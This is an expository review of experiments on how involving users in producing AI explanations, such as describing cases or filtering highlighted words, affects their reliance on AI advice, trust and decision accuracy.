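# Effects of user involvement in generating AI explanations on reliance and trust

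## Taking part in an explanation of AI advice, and how its effects are measured

AI advice is a prediction or recommendation from an AI system that a person may follow or reject. Lenders use it on loan applications and hospitals use it on scans, and the person who receives it usually makes the final decision. The advice often comes with an explanation, which is information meant to show why the AI gave that advice. A finished explanation is one that the system produces alone and the user only reads. User involvement is any action by which the user helps determine what an explanation contains or concludes.

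A loan officer has to decide on an application from a self-employed baker. The AI advises her to refuse it and lists irregular monthly income, two late payments last year, and high debt for a business of that size as reasons. The officer reads the list and decides. The bank then changes the software so that she can help produce the explanation. Before any advice appears, she types in that the baker closed for two months to move premises, which she learned at the interview. She strikes out the late payments, because both fell in those two months, and asks to see the income figures for the year before. The list of reasons is now partly her own work. She probably knows more about the case, and she may like the software better, but whether she is more likely to make the right decision has to be measured separately.

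### Forms of involvement

Six kinds of user action recur in this field. Some change the explanation, some change the advice itself, and some change only the user's thinking.

| Form of involvement | What the loan officer does | Does the explanation change? | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the case | Enters facts that the file lacks | Yes, it can now refer to those facts | Yes, if the system computes with them |
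| Supplying reasons | States which considerations matter to her | Yes, the system can select or reorder reasons to match | Only if the system also reweighs them |
| Correcting | Marks a listed reason as mistaken | Yes | Often, once the system has learned from the correction |
| Editing | Rewrites a rule such as "refuse after two late payments" | Yes, directly | Only if the system decides by the edited rule |
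| Asking | Requests the income history, or asks why the advice was not to approve | Yes, her question selects the content | No |
| Drawing the conclusion | Receives evidence for and against, and concludes for herself | Only in its conclusion, which she provides | No, the system may not even recommend anything |

Of the six forms of participation, drawing the conclusion is the only one that can change the user's thinking while leaving the system unchanged. The other five can also change the user's thinking. For example, users who have to write down a reason must first think of one, even if the software ignores what they write. This makes experiments harder to interpret. If people decide better after supplying reasons, the cause may be the improved explanation or the act of writing. Only a comparison group that supplies reasons to a system that ignores them can separate the two effects.

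Forms of participation that alter the advice can also make errors harder to catch. The officer's description of the baker may pull the recommendation toward the view she already held. She and the AI then agree more often, which looks like a good sign, but neither can correct an error they share.

An older scheme sorts these actions by the direction in which information travels. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) drew on 222 papers in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* and separated active from passive involvement. Active users send something to the system, such as feedback, a correction or a changed setting, while passive users receive information from it. Some software supports both, such as a mood board tool that suggests an image, explains why and then takes the designer's feedback.

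Asking a question fits this scheme poorly. Eiband and colleagues classify a user who asks "why did the system do that?" as passive, because after asking she can only receive the answer, and a user who changes an input to see what would happen as active. Both count as involvement in the wider terminology used here, because in each case the user decides what the explanation will contain. Drawing the conclusion fits the scheme even less well. The officer who weighs the evidence alone would count as passive because she sends nothing to the system, although she does more of the reasoning than anyone else in the table.

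### Why researchers proposed involvement

Part of the motive for involving users in explanations comes from how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA's explainable-AI programme, traces the first generation of explaining systems to the 1970s and 1980s, when programs put their internal rules and goals into words. By 1990 some researchers were arguing that explanation is cooperative problem solving. The review connects this argument with the linguistic notion of common ground, the knowledge that two speakers share and update as they talk. Explaining what listeners already understand wastes their time and may make them doubt that they understood it. A finished explanation is the same for every reader, so it constantly runs this risk.

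In their review, Mueller and colleagues collected several ideas that give users a more active role. In explanation as exploration, people learn how a system behaves by probing it. In self-explanation, they work out their own explanation. In a co-adaptive dialogue, the user and the system adjust to each other. Mueller and colleagues also observed that studies of explainable AI tacitly leave participants to self-explain, and many later experiments support this.

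The other motive is disappointment with ready-made explanations, whose record was already mixed a few years ago. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) tabulated five earlier studies of the most common kind of explanation, which highlights the features that most influenced a single prediction. These explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong in two studies, made them worse at it in two and made no difference in one.

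More recent work suggests that many users hardly look at AI explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 300 people each predict whether 15 university students would drop out. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. Most also saw an explanation with the suggestion. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling the reader to pick the incorrect option, and 87% of the participants shown this text missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

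The 87% needs a caveat because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with what every participant had just chosen, and people spent only about half as long on an explanation when the AI agreed with them. Participants who made their final choice within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those who took more than twenty, so the quick participants were not careless. They seem to have skipped explanations they felt they didn't need. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but hardly well enough to be the safeguard that human oversight is meant to provide. Spillner and colleagues had set out to test other hypotheses and analysed these patterns only after seeing the data, so the figures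 are better evidence that a problem exists than of what causes it.

A preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses and analysis the researchers fix in advance, found the same weakness in a setting where haste is a less likely cause. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The AI was right on 75% of the listings, and the interface kept each listing on screen for at least twenty seconds. Written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Accuracy still rose. When an AI is right 75% of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more often will produce more correct answers, whether or not they have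 learned to spot its mistakes.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) also used car prices, to study how explanations affect people's impressions of an AI. The researchers asked 200 participants to classify twelve cars as above or below $15,000 with help from an AI whose accuracy was set at 50%. Participants who found the AI more transparent switched more often to its right answers and, by almost the same amount, to its wrong ones (path coefficients of 0.174 and 0.173). They also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting wrong advice. These results concern participants' perceptions and are weaker evidence about explanations themselves, whose presence correlated only weakly with either kind of switch. Over the twelve cars, the average participant switched from a right answer to a wrong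 one 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times.

These findings seem to support involving users, since a user who has to correct a reason cannot easily skip it. Spillner and colleagues themselves suggest letting users choose which features the system explains. But a design that gets people to engage with an explanation may not help them judge it. In the same study, participants spent about four times as long on full-text explanations as on the suggestion alone. Yet participants with no prior experience of AI who read those explanations switched to the AI's suggestion in 76.7% of the cases where it was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong.

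### Four outcomes, and the one they leave out

Studies of involvement mostly report some mixture of four outcomes.

*Information gain* is what the user learns about the case, the task or the AI (it is unrelated to the machine learning quantity of the same name). The loan officer might learn that seasonal income is common among bakers, or that the software treats every late payment alike. Eiband and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a single output, of the process behind outputs, of how to operate the system, and of background such as who built it and why. Researchers measure information gain by testing people or by asking them how much they learned. For example, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, showed participants four new bird photographs with explanations and had them predict which species the AI would name. Self-reports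 are easier to collect but less reliable, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

*Independence from the advice* is how little the AI's recommendation, right or wrong, changes the user's final decision. *Reuse intention* is the user's stated willingness to use the system again. *Attitude* is the user's evaluation of the system, such as how satisfied she is with it or how competent she finds it.

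Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is the user's reported belief that she can depend on the system, and questionnaires measure it with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". Reliance is the act of following the system's advice in a decision. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that his proposal is the best one available. She may also trust him in general but reject a proposal that she can see is mistaken. Trust ratings and behaviour do not always match in experiments, so neither can substitute for the other.

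Unlike these measures, appropriate reliance takes account of whether the advice was correct. It means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A bank that wants good loans needs appropriate reliance from its officers. It may also want them to be informed, independent and content, but those qualities don't guarantee correct decisions.

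Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" in different ways. Schemmer and colleagues apply it only when a person with AI advice performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They call the pair of measures described below "appropriateness of reliance". Their stricter standard can be hard or easy to meet for reasons that have little to do with judgement. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, the AI was right on only 58% of the photographs and participants started out about as accurate. On average, every group met the standard, including the group that saw no explanations. Here, "appropriate reliance" has its plain meaning, applied case by case.

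### First decision, advice, final decision

In the usual experiment, the participant decides alone, then sees the AI's advice with whatever explanation or involvement the researchers are testing, then decides again. Psychologists developed this design for human advisers and called it the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who makes the decision.

The first decision matters because a final decision that matches the AI's advice doesn't show that the user relied on it. If the officer and the AI both favour refusal and she refuses, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or on her own judgement. Mishra and colleagues recorded no first decision, so some of the participants they classify as following correct advice would have given that answer anyway. However, asking people to decide before they see the advice is itself a mild kind of cognitive forcing (a design that makes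 users think before they can accept advice), so even the comparison group does some of the thinking that involvement requires. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less often they gave it up.

When decisions are numbers, such as a price or a probability, the standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

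Suppose the loan officer first estimates the baker's risk of default at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.25. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it fully, so a lower value means more independence. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The formula also leaves out the true risk, so a weight of 0.25 doesn't show whether she was right to discount the advice or should have followed it more closely.

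For decisions between fixed answers, Schemmer and colleagues built a two-part measure that takes into account which answer is correct. It excludes every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. This loses little information, at least in yes-or-no tasks. In the student experiment, people abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed in only 0.68% of cases. The measure then divides the disagreements into two groups, according to whether the person or the AI was right.

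Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps the right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A user who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never switches scores the reverse. Only users who can tell right advice from wrong do well on both. A quick way to check for this is to compare how often people switch when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong (1 minus relative self-reliance). If the two rates are equal, users' switching doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, even if they often keep their own answer.

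Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. One group also saw which words had counted most in the AI's prediction. Casolin and colleagues applied the measure to 274 people naming birds, who saw no explanation, highlighted image regions, similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both kinds of explanation. The last column below is the rate of switching to right advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice.

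| Task and explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Gap between switching rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, none | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8.3 points |
| Birds, none | 41.1% | 88.8% | 29.9 points |
| Birds, highlighted regions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.8 points |
| Birds, similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28.3 points |
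| Birds, both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23.1 points |

The first row shows why both measures are needed. Participants without explanations kept about 72% of their right answers against wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that they could recognise bad advice. But they switched about as often when the AI was right (roughly 30% of cases) as when it was wrong (28%), so they were reluctant to switch whatever the quality of the advice. Highlighted words helped somewhat, raising relative AI reliance (at the edge of statistical significance, p = 0.05) without significantly lowering relative self-reliance. In the bird task, people whose explanations contained photographs accepted more right advice than those who saw highlighted regions (higher relative AI reliance), but also more wrong advice than those who saw no explanation (lower relative self-reliance).

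The result can also depend on how researchers combine the cases. If they pool everyone's decisions, people who start out with many wrong answers supply most of the cases for relative AI reliance, so the figure mostly reflects their behavior. Casolin and colleagues therefore computed both measures for each participant and averaged each across participants. When a participant had no cases of the kind a measure required, the researchers entered 50%.

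### When more independence makes decisions worse

An invented example shows what the two measures capture that a measure of independence does not. Loan officers work through a set of applications with a finished explanation of the AI's advice. In 40 of them, the officer's first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and the officer switches to the AI's answer in 24, so relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60. In another 20, the officer's first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and the officer keeps that answer in 15, so relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

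The bank then introduces a design in which officers help to produce the explanation. In the first group, they now switch to the AI's answer in only 16 of the 40 cases, so relative AI reliance falls to 0.40. In the second, they keep their own answer in 18 of the 20, so relative self-reliance rises to 0.90. Over all 60 disagreements, the officers become more independent, keeping their own answer 42 times instead of 31, but they make worse decisions. They lose 8 correct answers in the first group and gain 3 in the second, so their correct decisions fall from 39 to 34. A study that measured only independence would report the design as a clear success.

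The outcome depends on the mix of cases as much as on the officers' behaviour. If the AI were instead right in 20 of the disagreements and wrong in 40, and the officers behaved the same way, the new design would lose 0.20 × 20 = 4 correct answers and gain 0.15 × 40 = 6. With these changes in behaviour, the design increases the number of correct answers only if the AI is wrong in more than four disagreements for every three in which it is right.

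In an experiment, the researchers choose how often the AI is right. It was right 50% of the time in the hotel study and the study by Matschak and colleagues, 58% in the bird study, 73% in the student study and 75% in the study by Mishra and colleagues. A design that makes people keep their own answers will tend to look better when the AI is right 50% of the time than when it is right 75% of the time, even if people behave identically in both cases.

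## Describing the case to the AI before it gives advice

Many people who receive AI advice know too little to strike out a mistaken reason, as a loan officer can when she knows what late payments usually mean. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) studied people in this position. They call it a knowledge imbalance, meaning that the AI alone would do the task far more accurately than the person alone. They had users describe the case to the AI before it gave its advice, since even someone who cannot name a bird can see the colour of its breast.

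The 28 participants, mostly graduate students, identified birds in 24 photographs. The researchers picked uncommon species and avoided names such as "red-winged blackbird", which anyone could check against the picture. In a test beforehand, participants named on average only 0.79 of five birds, although three of the five were common. The AI was right on 15 of the 24 photographs (63%). The researchers didn't tell participants this figure or whether any suggestion was right, so participants couldn't learn how accurate the AI was during the task.

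### One photograph under three procedures

Suppose a photograph shows a Le Conte's sparrow and the AI suggests a Savannah sparrow. This example is invented, but the wrong suggestions in the study were also lookalikes.

The simplest procedure is *asking* ("parallel decision-making" in the paper). The participant looks at the photograph and clicks a button to get the AI's suggestion. "Savannah sparrow" appears, and she can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether she agrees.

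In *describing* ("split decision-making"), she has to describe the bird before she gets a suggestion. She enters one attribute at a time by picking a body part, a characteristic and a value from menus, for instance "breast, colour, buff". She decides which attributes matter, and she can delete the last one or start again. Once she has entered at least three, "Savannah sparrow" appears with the same question.

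In *guided describing* ("collaborative decision-making"), the AI also suggests which attributes to describe. Three suggestions, perhaps breast pattern, crown colour and bill shape, appear beside the photograph, and a new one appears whenever she fills one in. She can also add her own attributes. After she has made at least three entries, the AI again gives its advice, "Savannah sparrow".

Gomez and colleagues fixed the AI's suggestions in advance, so the description had no effect on them. This kept the AI equally accurate throughout. After every change to the description, the software played a two-second animation as if the AI were processing it. Each participant used each procedure on eight photographs, five with right suggestions and three with wrong ones, in random order.

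### More agreement with right and wrong suggestions alike

Gomez and colleagues hypothesised that more involvement would lead people to follow the AI more often, get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, show more trust in their behaviour, and think better of the AI and of working with it.

| | Asking | Describing | Guided describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 76 of 224 (34%) | 112 of 224 (50%) | 108 of 224 (48%) |
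| Right suggestions accepted | Not reported | 71 of 140 (51%) | 66 of 140 (47%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | Not reported | 41 of 84 (49%) | 42 of 84 (50%) |
| Average time to decide | 7.50 seconds | 5.71 seconds | 5.36 seconds |
| "Worked together as a team" (1 to 5) | 2.36 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| "I trusted the AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Preferred for future use | 14% | 11% | 75% |

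The results support the hypothesis about agreement, which the researchers based on Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people follow a forecast more closely when they can adjust it. In a logistic regression that allowed for some people agreeing more readily than others, the odds of agreeing were 2.48 times as high with describing as with asking, and 2.25 times as high with guided describing (both p < 0.001).

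Participants rarely answered "no" (5 of 672 answers), so the researchers counted "not sure" as disagreement. The extra agreement therefore came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have said "not sure". Participants gave that answer 145 times in the asking condition, 112 times in the describing condition and 114 times in the guided describing condition. This drop in doubt would be an improvement if it had happened mainly where the AI was right.

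With both describing and guided describing, participants did about as well as chance at choosing which of the AI's suggestions about the photographs to accept. They accepted 51% of the right suggestions and 49% of the wrong ones with describing, and 47% and 50% with guided describing. Of all the suggestions they accepted, 63% were right with describing and 61% with guided describing, while 63% of the AI's suggestions were right overall.

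Gomez and colleagues don't report acceptance of right and wrong suggestions separately for asking, but their regressions allow a rough estimate. A participant with an average tendency to agree would have accepted about 26% of right suggestions and 33% of wrong ones, so people probably couldn't tell them apart there either.

The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 1.95 times as high with describing as with asking (p = 0.056), and 2.07 times as high with guided describing (p = 0.038). The odds of rejecting a right suggestion were 0.35 times as high with describing as with asking (p < 0.001), and 0.43 times as high with guided describing (p = 0.004). Gomez and colleagues treat this drop in rejected right suggestions as partial support for their second hypothesis, which was about telling right suggestions from wrong ones. But the extra agreement alone explains the drop, and there is no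 sign in the counts that participants could tell the two apart. In their abstract, they report the extra agreement and the more favourable perceptions but not the rise in accepted wrong suggestions.

### Signs of trust and opinions of the AI

Gomez and colleagues treated quick decisions and short descriptions as signs of trust. Participants decided faster after describing the bird (F(2, 54) = 20.66, p < 0.001). With guidance, they also entered slightly fewer attributes (3.41 on average against 3.66, p < 0.001), and the AI had proposed 84% of them. But people who decided faster didn't report more trust (r = 0.07, p = 0.544). Those who wrote longer descriptions reported slightly more trust, the opposite of what the researchers had assumed, though neither correlation was significant (r = 0.34 for describing and 0.30 for guided describing). The researchers concluded that the third hypothesis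 had failed. A simpler explanation for the faster decisions is that timing started when the suggestion appeared, and by then anyone who had described the bird had already studied it.

Support for the fourth hypothesis, which Gomez and colleagues based partly on work by Smith-Renner and colleagues on feedback to AI systems, is mixed. Participants rated nine statements after each procedure. Their sense of working with the AI as a team rose sharply (F(2, 54) = 14.96, p < 0.001). They also rated its suggestions as more helpful with guided describing than with asking (4.11 against 3.57; p = 0.013 across the three procedures), and rated the AI as more knowledgeable with guidance (4.11, against 3.75 for each of the other procedures; p = 0.022). The increase in reported trust was not significant (p = 0.078). The researchers tested each statement separately, and only the teamwork result would remain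 significant after a standard correction for nine tests.

Three quarters of the participants wanted to use guided describing in future. Describing without guidance was the least popular procedure, although participants agreed with the system's suggestions just as often when using it. How often people accept a system's suggestions is therefore a poor guide to whether they would choose to use it again. Because every participant tried all three procedures and could see how they differed, some may have given the more interactive ones the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

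### Possible causes of the extra agreement

Gomez and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to people taking part in producing the suggestion. A sense of ownership would fit some of the ratings. Agreement that the AI had contributed more than the participant fell from 4.14 when participants asked for the suggestion to 3.54 when they described the case, although they had contributed nothing to the suggestions.

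Another possible explanation is that participants may have assumed an AI would do better with their description than without it. A description can give a real AI information that it lacked, which would give users good reason to accept more of its advice. Here the suggestions were fixed, so the descriptions couldn't have improved them, but participants didn't know that.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory offers some support for this. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) had 35 people label road images as mock training for AI driving assistants. Participants rated an assistant as more capable when they had drawn boxes around the objects they considered relevant than when they had only listed those objects in words. They chose the objects in both cases, so having a say cannot explain the difference. A belief that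 precise labels make a better AI can explain it, but drawing boxes also takes more effort, which may itself create a sense of ownership.

The remaining possible cause is insight into how the AI works, which is the study's only link with explanation. Participants saw the attributes on which a suggestion was supposedly based, but those attributes had played no part in it, and the software never gave a reason for a suggestion. Participants therefore gained at most an impression of insight, and that impression seems to have had little effect on agreement. Guided describing also showed them which attributes the AI supposedly considered important, but it led to no more agreement than describing alone.

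In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) separately tested the effects of letting people adjust a model's forecasts and showing them how it made those forecasts. In their preregistered experiment, 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more willing to use it than people who couldn't. Showing people plots of how weather and time of day affected the forecasts made no significant difference.

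Those participants controlled the model's output, but a user who describes a bird controls its input, which may have less effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose how to train a model. Choosing the training algorithm made them less reluctant to use the model, but changing its inputs didn't. Selecting inputs for training is more abstract than describing a bird in front of you, so this result is only weak evidence against an effect of ownership.

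Researchers could add a group of participants who describe the bird but know that the AI will ignore their description. This would show how much of the extra agreement comes from the effort of describing the bird or from looking more closely at the photograph.

If the AI did use the descriptions, its accuracy would no longer be fixed and could fall. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) examined models that predict from attributes a person can correct. Researchers usually assume that these corrections are certain and right. When Collins and colleagues simulated people who were unsure about attributes in chest X-rays and images of digits, corrections helped the models much less. Training the models on moderately uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit. Someone who can't decide whether a bird's breast is buff or yellow would probably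 give uncertain descriptions, and a study with fixed suggestions cannot measure how much these would reduce the AI's accuracy.

### Users who know too little to check the advice

Gomez and colleagues did not record participants' answers before the AI gave its advice. Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires these first answers, but most participants would have had none to give. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction about each case. When someone can't, it is hard to tell whether they relied on the advice or simply had no other answer.

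Describing a bird doesn't teach a participant what the species suggested by the AI looks like, which she needs to know to check the suggestion. If she described the breast as buff, she can reject "Savannah sparrow" only if she already knows that Savannah sparrows have streaked breasts. Her description may also mislead her if she treats the AI's suggestion as independent confirmation of what she saw, since the suggestion was partly based on that description.

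Without that knowledge, she has no grounds for treating one suggestion differently from another. Whether more agreement is good for her then depends on how accurate the AI is and how much mistakes cost. Count a right identification as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of *c*, and "not sure" as 0. Each set of eight photographs had five right suggestions and three wrong ones, so accepting all of them yields

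5 − 3*c*

which is positive only if *c* is below 5/3, or about 1.67. A birdwatcher might be happy with that. In medicine, acting on a wrong diagnosis may cost far more than acting on a right one gains, and a procedure that turns "not sure" into "yes" would then do harm. It would also remove a useful signal, because a user who admits to being unsure can still call in an expert.

If the AI were instead nearly always right, extra agreement would improve results, but the person would add nothing as a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues recommend giving novices training or built-in expertise so that they can interpret the advice. They also suggest repeating the test with a smaller gap in knowledge and an AI that responds to its users.

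### A model that responds to its users

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that meets both conditions. Each of the 342 participants classified the birds in ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Participants without AI chose correctly 73% of the time.

The model in this study works in two steps. It detects which of six attributes are present, such as a striped chest, and then calculates the species from those attributes alone. One group of participants could switch any attribute on or off and see whether the predicted species changed. They were correcting the model's description rather than writing their own, but the model used their corrections in its prediction. Switching attributes also showed them which attributes go with which species, something participants in the earlier bird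 study never learned.

The researchers selected the photographs so that the model was right on eight of the ten given to each participant. The table gives participants' accuracy. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, and rounding could shift them by up to five points.

| What participants saw | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
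| Predicted species | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Species and attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Species and attributes they could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of support helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with support seem to have done worse than people without it, though none of these differences was statistically significant. People who could change the attributes were one point more accurate overall than people who could only see them. Their accuracy also didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only the predicted species (p = 0.637).

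Of the 86 participants who could change attributes, 30 never did. Without those 30, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the predicted species (p = 0.049), and its accuracy on the model's mistakes rises from 60% to 65%. The participants who made changes mostly made sensible ones. Across the group, people altered 33% of the attributes that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

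Leaving out the passive third of a group favours that group, because it compares only the keener members with everyone in another group. Bogani and colleagues concede this but doubt that it explains the whole gain. In a companion experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and leaving out those who never changed an attribute brought no comparable improvement. This only partly answers the objection, because close attention may help more with a bird's visible markings than with email attributes such as "time pressure", which are partly a matter of opinion. Participants were also no more accurate on emails when they had changed an attribute (82%) than when they hadn't (83%).

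Being able to change attributes did not raise overall trust in either experiment. People who had changed attributes agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only its predictions (median ratings of 4 against 5 for birds, and 3.5 against 4 for emails). In the study with fixed suggestions, involvement had improved people's opinion of the AI. The results probably differ because people could see the sparrow model make mistakes, such as missing a stripe that they then had to switch on, whereas participants in the earlier study had no way to detect the AI's errors.

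## Telling the AI which reasons matter

Participants who switched an attribute in the sparrow model could change its prediction as well as the description behind it. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), users could influence the explanation but not the prediction. They indicated which words mattered in film reviews, and the system then played down any word in its explanations that it predicted they would consider irrelevant.

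The idea comes from research on how people choose which reasons to give. Someone explaining a fatal car crash mentions that the driver was drunk and leaves out most of the chain of events. Explanation software usually shows whatever weighed most in the model's calculation, even if it means nothing to the reader. People may pick the most relevant reasons, the most surprising ones, or those the listener can do something about. Lai and colleagues tested only selection by relevance.

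### From ten practice reviews to a filtered explanation

The AI was a language model that the researchers trained on only 200 film reviews, so that it would make mistakes. It correctly classified 85.2% of a test set as positive or negative. Its ordinary explanation came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The ten words with the largest estimated contributions appeared in blue if they counted towards a positive verdict and red if towards a negative one, with darker shades for larger contributions.

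In an invented example, a film review reads, "I expected to hate this film. The story is thin and no one will call it a masterpiece, but the cast is wonderful and I left happy." The AI misclassifies this positive review as negative. It highlights "hate", "thin", "this", "story", "is" and "no" in red, and "masterpiece", "cast", "wonderful" and "happy" in blue. The system filters this explanation in four steps.

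1. *Input.* The user first reads ten other reviews, chosen because their influential words occur in many reviews. With open-ended input, she writes down the words that matter to her own judgement. With critique-based input, she sees the AI's highlighted words and marks whether she agrees that each one is important.
2. *Inference.* The system trains a small statistical model on her answers, which supply about 100 examples. The model represents each word by 100 numbers, and these are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. If she picked "excellent" and "amazing", it will probably infer that "wonderful" matters to her too.
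3. *Selection.* The small model then checks the ten highlighted words in the new review. Here it keeps "hate", "thin", "masterpiece", "wonderful" and "happy", and rejects the other five.
4. *Display.* The rejected words turn grey. The verdict is still "negative", but three of the five coloured words now support the right answer, compared with four of ten before.

Users have less influence over this process than they might think. With critique-based input, people tended to disagree with any word that conflicted with the overall tone of a review, even when the AI had coloured it correctly. The researchers therefore didn't treat a "disagree" as evidence that a word was irrelevant. They trained the small model on words users had endorsed, with random other words from the same reviews as examples of irrelevant ones.

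### Own input and a panel's input

The first study had 118 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. About 40 gave open-ended input, about 40 gave critique-based input, and about 40 gave none and saw the original explanations. All of them then judged the same 20 new reviews with the AI's help. The second study had 161 participants, none of whom gave input. Lai and colleagues built a single filter from the first study's critiques by majority vote. Some participants saw explanations with this filter, and others saw the original ones. Half of each group judged the same 20 reviews as before, and half judged randomly drawn reviews. In both studies, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

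The table compares each kind of filtered explanation with the original explanations.

| Outcome | Own input, same 20 reviews | Panel's input, same 20 reviews | Panel's input, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | No significant difference | 81.8%, up from 74.6% |
| Overreliance | No significant difference (p = 0.06) | No significant difference | 31.5%, down from 44.4% |
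| Felt understanding of the AI | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Perceived usefulness of the AI | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Workload | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time on the task | Slightly shorter (p = 0.06) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first study may have found no improvement for at least two reasons. Participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, so the results depended heavily on a few texts. The filters reduced errors on those two reviews but increased them on others, especially with open-ended input. The input was also uneven. Participants who criticised the AI's words endorsed 51.9 different words on average, while those who had to think of words themselves supplied only 11.1, mostly words of praise. None of the ten words they chose most often indicates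 a negative review. Filters built from so few words often greyed out the useful clues "best" and "like". Participants who gave open-ended input had the lowest accuracy and the highest overreliance, though neither difference was significant.

With random reviews, the panel's filter helped participants reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, as an explanation should. Overall agreement with the AI fell from 69.0% to 63.3%. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, these figures also give the rate of agreement with right advice, which went from 93.6% to 95.1%, so participants did not simply become more reluctant to follow the AI. Not all of this agreement was reliance, however, and the study can't show how much was, because Lai and colleagues recorded no first decisions and had no group that worked without AI.

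The filter seems to have helped by changing the colours readers saw. The share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% when the AI was wrong, but barely changed when it was right (77.7% and 79.2%). The AI's mistakes were often based on words such as "this" and "is", which people recognise as irrelevant. In effect, the filter added the panel's knowledge of language to an AI that had learned from 200 reviews. Readers could benefit just by following the colours, without thinking harder about the AI's reasoning.

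The benefit therefore depends on what the people giving input know. Lai and colleagues attribute the benefit to their participants' sound intuitions about film reviews, and say it is unclear whether input from people who know little about a task would have the same effect. The novices who described birds in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues might well have greyed out the markings that distinguish one sparrow from another.

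Overreliance fell significantly only among participants who had contributed nothing. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the work as a sign that people rely less on AI when they can contribute to its explanations. No participants gave their own input and then judged random reviews, so the studies cannot show whether a personal filter would have worked as well as the panel's.

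### What happens when half the advice is wrong

At its usual accuracy, the AI would have made about three mistakes in 20 reviews, too few to measure each person's overreliance well, so Lai and colleagues raised the number to ten. This makes the estimate more precise, but it also exaggerates how much the filter would improve decisions in ordinary use, because the filter helps mainly when the AI is wrong.

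The size of the exaggeration can be estimated by assuming that people would agree with right and wrong advice as often as they did with random reviews.

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with original explanations | Accuracy with filtered explanations | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (in the experiment) | 74.6% | 81.8% | 50% |
| 85.2% (the AI's accuracy on the test set) | 88.0% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
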